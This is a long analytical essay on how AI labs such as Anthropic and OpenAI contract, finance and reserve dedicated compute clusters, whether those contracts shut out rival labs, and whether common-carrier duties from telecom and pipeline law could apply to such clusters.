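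The evidence favours the first view for OpenAI and Anthropic. They have signed directly with several new suppliers, and Anthropic obtained a right to leave SpaceX that few sellers without competitors would grant. The second view fits most new labs better, because they can't offer the credit or prepayments needed to get a cluster built. There are exceptions, such as Reflection AI's deal with SpaceX. CoreWeave also has a new $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter customer contracts, which may suit smaller labs, but the loan equals less than 6% of the company's debt.

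SpaceX is independent of the hyperscalers, but it develops Grok, so it has the same conflict of interest as Google when it decides which labs to supply.

Many neoclouds will probably fail or merge. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently. That would leave about 40 of the 209 providers that SemiAnalysis counted in 2025, which is still plenty. Most of the firms that disappeared would be too small to matter to a frontier lab, and losing 100 of them would matter far less than losing CoreWeave.

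If a neocloud went bankrupt, its lenders could take over its clusters, keep the existing customers and look for a buyer. Labs might notice little change at first. But Saari and Wu expect hyperscalers to have the money to buy struggling competitors, and in a credit squeeze few others would. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave's clusters this way, the chips would keep running, but a lab negotiating its next contract would have one fewer supplier to choose from.

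## How training clusters are built for a single customer

A build-to-suit cluster is one that a developer designs, finances and builds for a single named customer. Very large clusters usually have a customer before they are built, because lenders want to see a signed customer before they pay for chips. The idea comes from property, where a supermarket chain that wants a warehouse may sign a long lease on an empty field, and the developer borrows against the lease to put up the building. With a training cluster, the equipment costs more than the building and goes out of date much sooner.

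### From empty site to expired contract

The developer starts with land and electricity. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned data-centre landlord, has leased out about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years and will hand it over during 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is enough power for about 190,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The customer often pays towards the power supply too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres.

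The customer then chooses the chips, which determines much of the remaining design, such as how much power each rack draws, how the building removes heat and how the network connects the racks. Anthropic's contract with the neocloud Nscale is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which many labs could use. Far fewer labs could use a cluster of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips without reworking their software.

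The offtake contract fixes the price, the length and what the customer owes if it needs less than expected. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a typical clause. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. If it used only $90 billion of services, it would owe another $20 billion.

Someone then borrows against the customer's promise to pay. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the shortfall up to that level. For example, if $40 billion is outstanding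 and the equipment sells for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. The lenders would recover $29 billion and lose the other $11 billion.

Broadcom also lends Anthropic some of the rent on its chips. Anthropic can pay the quarterly lease fees with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest is normally 9% a year, added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent paid with notes would become a debt of $1.56 billion after five years.

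The developer delivers the cluster in stages, and the customer starts paying for each stage once that stage is usable. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Delays hurt the supplier first, because it owes interest and rent whether or not the customer has begun to pay. The lab also loses time, which may be the greater loss. Lambda, another neocloud, hasn't finished securing a building for most of its Anthropic contract, and either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the deal if Lambda doesn't sign the lease in time.

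When the contract ends, the customer can try to renew it, and otherwise the owners look for another customer. Anthropic's TPU leases last five years and the lease on the Kentucky building lasts 20, so the building could house four generations of chips. An owner of old Nvidia GPUs can offer them to hundreds of companies, but fewer companies use TPUs, and Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that this makes them riskier to lease again.

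### Who owns the building, the chips and the right to use them

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, the $500 billion building programme that OpenAI announced with Oracle and the investment firms SoftBank and MGX. Amazon built Project Rainier, which includes the New Carlisle site in Indiana, for Anthropic. Anthropic also leases TPUs under a third kind of arrangement, in which it deals separately with a landlord and with the owner of the chips.

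| Project | Building | Chips | Right to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | Crusoe and Blue Owl, in whole or part | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Project Rainier | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's leased TPUs | Data-centre landlords | Companies set up by investors | Anthropic |

In all three cases the lab owns neither the building nor the chips, but nobody else can use them while the lab's contract runs. Amazon owns everything at New Carlisle, so it could in principle bring in a different customer when Anthropic leaves. To do the same at Abilene, Oracle would need both the chips and a continuing right to occupy the building. An investor that owns a few billion dollars' worth of TPUs would have to find both a site and a customer for them.

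### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its prospectus is the fullest public account of how a lab buys compute. Reuters saw a confidential version in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or due regardless of use.

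The 80% comes from four suppliers. Broadcom's leases ($161.2 billion) and the minimums for Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion) total $413.7 billion. The rest is a SpaceX contract that Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice and an AMD agreement with no fixed minimum.

Several of the figures rose within weeks. The table compares the September version with the latest figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and, for Google, from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

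| Supplier | September, billions | Latest, billions | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, five-year leases | $161.2 | $161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google, to July 2033 | $111.1 or more | $121.3 or more | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon, to April 2036 | $110 or more | $110 or more | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft, to May 2033 | $31.4 | $44.9 or more | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
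| Nscale, into 2033 | – | Up to $44.6 | After a serious breach, or if Nscale misses its targets |
| Lambda, into 2034 | – | $41.3 | After a serious breach, missed deadlines or failure to secure the building |
| AMD, from 2027 | Over $20 | Over $20 | After a serious breach by AMD |

The latest total is $900.9 billion, from an amendment that Anthropic filed on November 10. Anthropic repeated the figure in its final prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The financial press has reported at least four other totals, which differ in what they count and when.

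| Total, billions | When published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 | September | Six partners, with SpaceX at its maximum of $84.5 billion |
| $542–567 | October | Signed agreements worth $417 billion, plus TPU capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 | October | Every deal with a published sum, plus the same reserved capacity |
| $895.4 | November 2 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, without the reserved capacity |
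| $900.9 | November 10 | The same, updated |

The first version of the public prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the deals themselves. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports Fortune's calculation, and Tom's Hardware calculated a larger total. These totals mix minimums, which Anthropic must pay, with maximums, which it may never reach, and they omit deals whose price isn't in the prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, which the prospectus doesn't name.

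The deals with published sums total about $664 billion, counting SpaceX at its new maximum of $120.5 billion. Much of the remaining $237 billion is probably for buildings and power. Amazon's contract ends in 2036 and runs longer than any other big supply deal, but the commitments as a whole run to 2045.

Anthropic has committed to pay $900.9 billion for compute by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year until 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to keep growing to pay for these commitments.

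Even with these contracts, Anthropic ran short of compute. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term commitments, and told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Most of the $5 billion may have gone to SpaceX, which earned roughly that much from Anthropic in the same quarter.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

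Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if a supplier cut off its compute or raised the price. It also relies on the three companies for sales, and its relationships with their cloud businesses brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

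Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over one they left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that any of the three has mistreated Anthropic. Anthropic's spending to become less dependent on them is better evidence that it takes the risk seriously.

Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, other companies supply the land and power for a data centre and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic's recent deals with Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million a year per megawatt, while a powered building without computing equipment costs about $2 million. Anthropic won't save the whole $14 million difference, because it has to pay for chips, networking, financing and staff. If it can do the work as cheaply as the cloud company, it saves the profit that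 company would have made.

Anthropic Direct reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google's cloud more than its dependence on Google itself, because Anthropic's own data centres will rely heavily on TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom. 22V Research expects Broadcom's chips to supply over 70% of Anthropic's compute by the end of the decade. To limit this dependence, Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

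The suppliers' investments give them little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon has invested $13 billion but can own at most 12% of the company, and its shares carry no votes. Suppliers have more influence through the financing they provide. For example, Amazon will lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, in three parts, as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. If Anthropic switched to another supplier, it might miss those targets and lose the loan.

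### How OpenAI stopped relying on Microsoft

OpenAI, by contrast, began with Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies loosened the arrangement, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, which let it take any new order for compute before OpenAI gave the order to another provider. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025.

OpenAI has since spread its orders across Oracle ($300 billion over five years), CoreWeave ($22 billion), Google and Amazon. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that OpenAI raised its commitment to Amazon by $100 billion in early 2026. But OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, most of it still with Microsoft. New contracts take years to show up in spending because the supplier must first build the clusters. Oracle's contract alone averages $60 billion a year, so Microsoft's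 share should fall quickly as Oracle delivers.

The old pairings between cloud providers and AI labs have largely ended. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each now sell compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of them acting alone could shut out either lab.

### Why a long contract can be harmless

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson explained long contracts as a way to protect specialised investments. He described how a buyer may have many possible suppliers before it signs, but afterwards the two sides depend on each other. Suppose a developer builds a cluster for one lab. The cluster costs $100 million a month to finance and run, and the next-best tenant would pay only $60 million. Once it is built, the lab could threaten to leave unless the rent fell to $65 million, and the developer would do better to accept. A developer that expected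 this would not build the cluster. A take-or-pay contract prevents the problem by committing the lab to pay the agreed rent whether or not it uses the cluster.

The lab needs protection too. If a supplier raised the rent halfway through a training run, the lab could lose months by moving.

Paul Joskow tested the theory in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), using nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. Some utilities had built a power station next to a single mine, so neither side could easily find another partner. Their contracts tended to last many years longer than those of utilities that could buy from several mines. Contracts were also longer for coal from the western states, where mines were larger and utilities had fewer ways to transport coal from elsewhere.

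On this view, developers compete before the contract is signed. A lab invites several of them to bid and commits to the best offer for years. Once it has signed, the market looks like one supplier and one customer with no alternatives, even if ten companies bid.

### Why a long contract can keep others out

*Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (Aghion and Bolton, 1987) shows that a supplier can also use contracts to keep out competitors. Suppose a lab values a cluster at $100 million, and the only current supplier can build it for $50 million. A second supplier may arrive later, with costs equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100 million. Without a contract, the second supplier wins the business whenever its costs are below $50 million, which is half the time.

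Now suppose the current supplier offers a contract at $75 million, with a $50 million penalty for leaving. A newcomer has to charge $25 million or less to make switching worthwhile, so it wins only a quarter of the time. A newcomer with costs of $40 million stays out, even though its costs are lower than the current supplier's.

The lab is willing to sign because it gains $25 million on average with or without the contract, since the contract spares it from paying the full $100 million when no newcomer appears. The incumbent's average profit rises from $25 million to about $31 million, at the expense of newcomers that now have to charge less or stay out of the market.

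A take-or-pay minimum deters switching even more than this penalty does. Until Anthropic has used the minimum it must pay Google for, moving a job to another cloud saves it nothing, so a new supplier would have to offer compute almost free. But new suppliers can compete on equal terms for any compute the lab needs beyond that minimum.

Aghion and Bolton wrote about contracts that keep out suppliers, while new labs complain that older labs have reserved the clusters. The mechanism is similar, because a supplier that has promised a cluster to OpenAI would owe damages if it gave it to someone else, and a new lab would have to pay enough to cover those damages.

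Whether this harms new labs depends partly on whether the cluster would have existed without the contract. If a bank finances a site only because OpenAI has signed on, the contract adds capacity without taking any from other labs. During a chip shortage, though, accelerators that go to one site can't go to another, so at least some of the big labs' orders leave fewer chips for smaller labs. With a few years' notice, chip and memory makers can expand production in response to large orders, so the harm should shrink.

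### What the deals show

If contracts mainly protect specialised investments, the strictest terms should apply to equipment that few others could use. Anthropic's deals mostly fit this pattern. Its TPU leases allow almost no exit, while Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia capacity, apart from Microsoft's, is the easiest for Anthropic to leave. SpaceX offers the most generous exit terms, on clusters that already existed. Microsoft's contract is an exception because it covers standard Nvidia chips but is still very hard to leave.

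The length of the deals fits the theory less well. The building in Kentucky has a 20-year lease, as Williamson and Joskow would predict for an asset that can't be moved. But the leases on specialised TPUs are shorter than Lambda's contract for Nvidia GPUs. Even highly specialised chips lose value too quickly for anyone to want to lease them for 20 years.

A lab trying to deprive its rivals of compute would probably reserve more than it could use. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds its compute, and in the third quarter it was buying extra capacity at high short-term prices, which it would have had little reason to do if its chips were idle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected. He has a reason to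 reassure investors, but the short-term purchases support his claim.

The contracts also haven't kept new suppliers away from Anthropic. Since the middle of 2026, it has signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments and added Nscale and Lambda as suppliers. A lab growing this fast soon needs more compute than its minimums cover. If Anthropic stopped growing, the same minimums could shut out new suppliers for years, because it would have no work left to offer them.

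Suppliers also compete to finance their customers. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares when it agreed to supply the company with chips. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that Broadcom needs to offer guarantees like the one on Anthropic's leases to compete with Nvidia, which also supports some of its big customers' borrowing. This helps labs that suppliers want as customers, but it hurts a small chip company that might have a better product but can't guarantee $43 billion, the most that Broadcom could owe on the October deal.

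Some of the most useful evidence is secret. In the contracts it published, Anthropic redacted the price of each group of chips and the capacity targets behind Amazon's loan. A penalty much larger than the supplier's loss, or a clause stopping the supplier from serving rival labs, would suggest exclusion. All three big clouds serve both labs, so a complete ban on serving the other lab is unlikely, but a promise to serve one first is quite possible.

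The published terms are better explained by the protection of investment than by a plan to exclude anyone. But many contracts that are each reasonable can together leave a new lab with nothing to rent. European competition law recognises this problem. In *Delimitis* (1991), a case about bars that had agreed to buy their beer from one brewery, the European Court of Justice held that courts should assess the combined effect of all such contracts in the market, and then how much each brewery's contracts contributed to it.

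### How much capacity has a customer before it opens

No one publishes the share of new AI capacity that customers reserve in advance, but the figures on ownership and use allow a rough estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% to 24% of the world's working AI compute. If they quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's total triples, they will account for 27% to 36% of the compute added that year. Some of the labs' added compute, such as SpaceX's Colossus 1, was already running when they rented it. Deducting a fifth of their added compute for such clusters, which is a generous allowance, means the two labs will have reserved 22% to 29% of the world's new capacity before it opened.

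Some of the remaining capacity was never for rent. At the end of 2025, at most 73% of the world's AI chips either belonged to companies that might rent them out or were Google chips that served its cloud. Under the narrowest definition of the market that the ownership data support, the share was 56%. If new chips are divided the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic reserved between 30% and 52% of new rentable capacity.

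That is a low estimate of the total, because it leaves out every other customer, including Meta and Microsoft. The two labs may also have grown more slowly than assumed. If they grew only as fast as the world's total, the bottom of the range would fall from 30% to 20%.

The upper bound is close to 100%, at least for capacity about to open. SemiAnalysis found in spring 2026 that customers had booked everything due before August or September. Customers have booked less of the capacity due later, and in November CoreWeave still had some to sell for the period up to the end of 2027.

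So customers commit to between 20% and nearly all of rentable capacity before it opens. The share is probably well over half, and higher for the largest clusters, which are the hardest to finance without a customer. Order books also suggest a high share. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract, even though that total also included ordinary cloud services for thousands of businesses.

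A new lab that needs a cluster next spring therefore has to find one of the few without a tenant, or persuade a tenant to sublet. A lab that can wait until 2029 has more options, since developers are still looking for customers for sites that will open then, but it must persuade a lender now that it will be able to pay the rent until 2034.

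## Whether a duty to serve the public would reach dedicated clusters

A new lab that can't find an unleased cluster might ask the government to require cluster owners to accept it as a customer. American law has long required common carriers, such as railroads and telephone companies, to accept customers without favouritism. Cloud companies have no such duty. If Congress or a state created one, courts would have to decide whether it applied to build-to-suit clusters, which have only one customer.

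Courts would probably start from two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington, which contain the most useful definition of a common carrier. Both concern communications networks, so neither would settle what a new law about computing means.

### Holding out

The older case was about two-way radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) planned to license companies to run radio networks for customers such as taxi firms, and to exempt those companies from the rules for common carriers. An association of state regulators objected, but Judge Wilkey (1976) upheld the plan in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*.

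Under Wilkey's definition, a common carrier holds itself out to serve everyone who can use its service. It can turn people away when it is full, or when they want something it doesn't normally provide. A company is a private carrier, even if it has many customers, if it makes "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal".

Wilkey expected the radio companies to sign medium- or long-term contracts with a fairly stable group of customers. When a place opened up, a company might choose a new customer partly by how well its needs fitted with those of existing customers. These practices looked like private carriage, but opponents could challenge the companies' status again if they later began to serve all comers.

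Under the opinion, a company is a common carrier only if a law obliges it to serve all comers or the nature of its business gives good reason to think it will do so anyway. An agency can't call a company a common carrier just because that would suit the agency's goals.

The later case concerned an undersea cable between two of the US Virgin Islands. A subsidiary of AT&T planned to sell capacity in bulk to telephone companies and large businesses, negotiating each price based on the amount, contract length and technical requirements. The local telephone company argued that the buyers would use the cable to serve the public, so its owner was serving the public too. Judge Rogers (1999), in *Virgin Islands Telephone Corporation, Petitioner v. Federal Communications Commission*, accepted the FCC's view that only the owner's dealings with its own customers matter. By the same reasoning, a cluster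 doesn't become a public service just because hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot that runs on it.

By then the FCC had added a question to Wilkey's test of whether the owner would serve all comers. It also asked whether the public interest required the owner to do so, which in this case meant whether the owner had market power. The FCC found enough alternative facilities on the route, so it left the cable private. One of its bureaus kept the right to change the cable's status if conditions changed.

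The cable decision is weaker support for private carriage than it looks. The telephone company never disputed how the FCC had applied the test, so the court didn't rule on that. The court also deferred to the FCC's reading of an unclear statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop giving agencies that deference, although it left earlier decisions in place. Wilkey's opinion doesn't depend on deference, because he worked out the definition himself.

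Legislatures have more freedom than agencies to impose such a duty. Wilkey noted that Congress strictly regulated trucking in 1935 even though trucking was fairly competitive. So Congress probably wouldn't need to show that cluster owners have market power before requiring them to serve all comers. It would still need a good reason, and market power is the best one available.

Critics complain that cloud companies pick and choose among customers in a shortage. But under the test of holding out, the more a company does this, the more it looks like a private carrier, and the weaker the argument that it owes the public a duty even without a new law.

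### Five ways to supply chips

Hourly GPU rental is the clearest case of a company holding itself out to serve the public. A company such as AWS publishes a price and standard terms, and almost anyone who can pay may sign up. It can still refuse customers when it has no free machines. In *Unfinished Business*, a 2011 article on pipeline law, Barr notes that the Supreme Court once phrased the same exception as "if his coach be full".

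A company can restrict what customers may do and still hold itself out as serving the public, provided it applies the same rules to everyone. Its restrictions are harder to defend if it decides case by case. Nie and colleagues cite Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said it suspended Parler for failing to remove content that encouraged violence. A common carrier would have had to show that it treated similar customers the same way.

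Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it built for Anthropic, is almost certainly private carriage. It has one customer on a long, negotiated contract, whereas even the AT&T cable was meant to serve several. Amazon's hourly rentals wouldn't change this, because under communications law a company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a common-carrier service.

The FCC faced a similar problem with telephone companies, which were common carriers for calls but also leased out "dark" fibre, cable without the equipment that sends light through it. A court sent the matter back to the FCC in 1994. Fourteen years later, its *Order on Remand* (2008) concluded that the evidence was inadequate to call those leases common carriage. If a new lab relied on the same kind of argument, several generations of chips could pass before it got an answer.

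Meta's clusters are even less like a public service as long as Meta uses them only for itself. Oil pipelines are common carriers by statute, but as Barr explains, the Supreme Court has made an exception for a company that owns the well, the refinery and the pipeline between them. Meta similarly owns both the computers and the products that depend on them.

SpaceX is harder to classify, because it rents rivals the clusters that xAI built for itself. Under Wilkey's approach, the original purpose matters less than how SpaceX deals with customers today. It appears to negotiate with each customer separately, which makes it a private carrier even though some of them compete with its Grok models. If SpaceX rented some of its capacity at published prices to any lab that could pay, that part of the business would start to look like common carriage.

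A lab that sublets spare chips would usually also be a private carrier. Rogers cites an FCC ruling that companies with private networks don't become common carriers when they lease out excess capacity on a private basis. Likewise, a lab that sublet 5,000 GPUs to one start-up for six months wouldn't become a common carrier. The answer could change if the lab regularly offered its spare chips by the hour on a public marketplace to anyone who met the asking price.

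So the holding-out test alone would probably cover little besides hourly rentals. It would miss nearly all frontier-scale training compute, which labs either own or rent under negotiated contracts.

### A full pipeline

A legislature can avoid this result by declaring a whole industry to be common carriers, as Congress did with oil pipelines. These pipelines must carry oil on reasonable request, regardless of their contracts, and can't give anyone an unreasonable preference. The duty depends heavily on which statute applies. Regulators have treated pipelines under a separate offshore energy law as contract carriers, even though they do much the same job.

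A duty to serve all comers does not determine who gets space when a pipeline is full. Pipelines traditionally shared it among everyone who asked. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines and power lines, gives an example in *Oil Pipeline Capacity Allocation Issues and Anomalous Conditions* (2022). If a pipeline can carry 100 barrels and two companies each ask to send 100, each gets 50. If two more companies each ask for 100 the next month, each of the four gets 25.

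Nobody would finance a frontier cluster if its owner had to divide the chips among all the labs that asked for them. If 20 labs each asked for all 100,000 chips, each would get 5,000, including the lab whose payments were supposed to cover the loan.

Other pipelines divide most of their space according to past use. SFPP, a pipeline company, gave 95% to its regular customers in proportion to their average shipments over the previous 12 months, and FERC requires pipelines that use this method to leave some space for newcomers. Airlines shipped less jet fuel during the Covid-19 pandemic, and then complained that this had reduced their later share. If computing time were divided this way, a lab that paused training for a few months would also lose part of its later share, so it might run worthless work on its chips to avoid that.

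### Guaranteed space for anchor customers

Neither method gives lenders much certainty, which is a problem for modern pipelines. Like data-centre developers, pipeline developers often rely on long contracts with anchor customers to finance construction. Since 2006, FERC has developed a compromise that lets a pipeline guarantee space to these customers. According to Barr, the pipeline can do this only with new capacity, can't displace existing customers and has to leave substantial capacity open to others.

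The open share is commonly at least 10%. In *Kinder Morgan Pony Express Pipeline LLC and Hiland Crude, LLC* (2012), FERC approved a project that set aside 90% of its capacity for customers with long contracts and 10% for new customers. Canada's regulator allowed the Keystone pipeline to leave only 5.75% open for short-term customers.

FERC explains in the Federal Register why this isn't unfair discrimination. A customer without a contract can decide each month whether to use the pipeline, while one with a long contract gives the owner a dependable income and makes planning easier. The two are not "similarly situated", so the owner can treat them differently, but must first hold an open season, a period in which anyone interested has an equal chance to sign a long contract on the same terms.

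If the same rule applied to a 100,000-chip cluster like the one OpenAI used for Astra, the anchor lab would get 90,000 chips. A training run that took 100 days on the whole cluster would take about 111. The extra 11 days would matter to a lab in a race, but probably wouldn't be decisive.

The other 10,000 chips would help smaller labs more than new frontier labs. If the chips were GB200s, they could repeat the training run for Llama 3 70B in about 12 days. To match Astra's cluster, a lab would need the open tenth of the chips at each of ten such sites, with fast links between the sites.

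Sharing the open chips is also harder than sharing space for oil. Half a shipment of oil is still worth about half as much, but a lab with too few chips may have no use for them. If 20 labs applied, each would get 500 chips, and the Llama run would take about 230 days. The owner could instead let each lab use all 10,000 chips for 18 days a year. Each lab would get as much computing as if the chips were split, but could finish a model in a single turn.

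Merchant power lines follow a looser rule. Their developers recover the cost from customers that choose to buy capacity, rather than from every household in a region. Since 2013, FERC has let developers sell all of a new line's capacity through private negotiations if they first advertise it widely and afterwards report how they chose among the bidders. If this rule applied to compute, OpenAI could still take a whole cluster, but other labs would hear about the site in time to make an offer.

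The table compares these rules, assuming that 20 labs each want the whole cluster.

| Rule | Anchor lab's chips | Chips for others |
|---|---|---|
| Private contract | 100,000 | None |
| Equal sharing | 5,000 | 5,000 for each of the other 19 labs |
| Sharing by past use, as at SFPP | Up to 95,000 | At least 5,000 for newcomers |
| Long contracts with a 10% open share | 90,000 | 10,000 to share |
| Merchant power line | Up to 100,000 | Whatever they win in the bidding |

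### What the proposals would cover

The most detailed proposal for the cloud is the sample bill by Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. It covers companies of any size that offer computing infrastructure or a platform for building software as a cloud service. A company that keeps its computers for its own use is exempt, and Ramzanali gives Meta's data centres as an example.

The bill doesn't mention clusters that one customer leases in full, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether it covers them. Its definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and describes on-demand access to a "shared pool" of computing resources that a provider can supply quickly and with little effort. A cluster that takes two years to build for one lab hardly fits that description. But the same NIST document also includes private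 clouds, which an outside company may own and run for the exclusive use of one organisation.

Even if the bill covered dedicated clusters, its main duty might have little effect on them. That duty would forbid a provider to discriminate in access, price or quality among "similarly situated users". If courts followed FERC's reasoning about pipelines, a start-up that wanted 500 GPUs for six months wouldn't be similarly situated to Anthropic with a ten-year commitment. The start-up could demand the same treatment as other start-ups, but not a share of Anthropic's cluster.

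Some of the bill's specific bans would have more effect. The bill would forbid discounts for large volumes or for promises to spend a certain amount. Labs could still sign long contracts, but these would be less attractive because they couldn't bring a lower price. Providers would also have to publish all their prices, including some that Anthropic has kept out of its public filings. A company that broke these rules could owe an injured customer three times the customer's losses.

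The biggest difficulty is the combination of such broad coverage with structural separation, which would give a covered provider 12 months to part with any business that develops AI models for customers. On a literal reading, SpaceX would have to sell Grok, sell its rental business, or stop renting out clusters. If it stopped renting, labs would lose one of the few suppliers of the very largest sites.

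Meta would face the same choice as soon as it rented out spare chips, so it would have a strong reason not to. A lab that sublet idle GPUs might also count as a cloud provider, and it could hardly give up developing models. In a shortage, a law that leads owners not to rent out spare chips hurts the small labs it is meant to help.

Ramzanali could fix much of this by exempting companies that rent out only a little capacity. He rejects a size threshold, arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that newcomers should meet the same standards. The first reason fits general cloud services but not accelerator rental, where most of the 200 or so providers are tiny.

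Nie and colleagues suggest that state utility commissions could require cloud providers to treat customers fairly and set clear prices. They think the cloud suits such regulation better than search engines or social media do, because it can offer every customer the same neutral service. The argument works well for hourly rentals but poorly for build-to-suit clusters, which developers design around one customer's choice of chips. State rules would also give developers a reason to build in states without them.

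### Escaping into private contracts

If a duty applied only to hourly rentals, providers could avoid it by offering fewer of them. Some neoclouds have already stopped taking small or short orders during the shortage, even without such a duty. A narrow duty could speed up this change and leave start-ups with a legal right to a service that fewer companies sell.

FCC figures show that the share of undersea cable capacity outside the common-carrier rules rose from 22.5% to 93.4%. Over the same period, capacity on common-carrier cables grew tenfold, while capacity on other cables grew nearly 500-fold. So the shift came mainly from new private cables, not from owners converting old ones. The figures don't prove that owners wanted to escape the duty to serve the public, because cable companies also need large early customers to help pay for construction and might have chosen private contracts anyway.

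Congress has closed this kind of gap before. Standard Oil refused to carry producers' oil unless they sold it to the company first, so that on paper its pipelines carried only its own oil. Congress extended the common-carrier rules to pipelines in 1906, and the Supreme Court applied them to Standard Oil's pipelines in 1914. A law on compute could likewise cover every cluster above a certain size that an owner lets others use, whatever the parties call the arrangement in their contract.

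The law could then require companies to reserve a share of capacity for customers without contracts, as on pipelines. Pipeline capacity is much the same throughout, but chips vary widely. If the rule applied to a company's whole fleet, the company could put its newest chips under private contracts and meet its quota with old ones. FERC (2019) considered a plan that divided capacity in a similar way. SFPP wanted to keep its existing capacity to Tucson for customers without contracts and serve customers with contracts from an expansion. That division does no harm if both parts deliver oil equally well. For compute, the reserved share would have to apply to each new cluster separately.

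Open bidding for new sites would be less disruptive, since the winner would keep its chips. But a fair auction can still give all the capacity to the richest bidder. FERC (2019) describes how the pipeline company Medallion planned to divide capacity if customers wanted more than the 90% available for long contracts. Medallion would rank bids by the present value of the promised payments, with credit for the amount of capacity and for any payment in advance. Under similar rules, a lab that could prepay for 90,000 chips over five years would beat almost any newcomer.

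The auction would work even worse if the owner's lab could bid. Google could have its AI division bid $20 per GPU-hour for a cluster worth $5 per GPU-hour. The money would stay within Google, while an outside lab would have to pay cash to match the bid.

FERC has struggled with the same problem. Under proposed guidance in the Federal Register (2020), a pipeline's sister companies could still win long contracts, and a lack of outside customers wouldn't by itself be evidence of favouritism. FERC later drafted a new policy on such contracts but withdrew it in February 2026, according to its *Summaries February 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). A rule for clusters could count only bids from outside labs, or make the owner's lab pay the highest outside bid.

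The duty could instead apply only after the first contract ends, when the owner would have to offer the cluster openly. Lenders would worry less, because by then the customer should have paid for most of the equipment. But new labs would get chips that were already five years old. They would gain more from a duty that covered the building and its power supply, which last much longer. It is then unclear who should owe the duty. At Abilene, the chips and the buildings have different owners, so none of them could offer a new lab a working cluster alone.

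A duty that applied when contracts expired could also lead labs to sign contracts for 10 or 20 years instead of five. A regulator could limit the length of contracts, but that would make new buildings harder to finance.

### What the duty would cost investors

The cost of a 10% reserve depends heavily on what the owner may charge for it. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the anchor lab might pay $5 per chip-hour while short-term customers would pay $9.50. If the owner can charge the higher price, the 10,000 chips in the reserve bring in about $394 million a year more than under the anchor's contract, so the reserve could be profitable while the shortage lasts.

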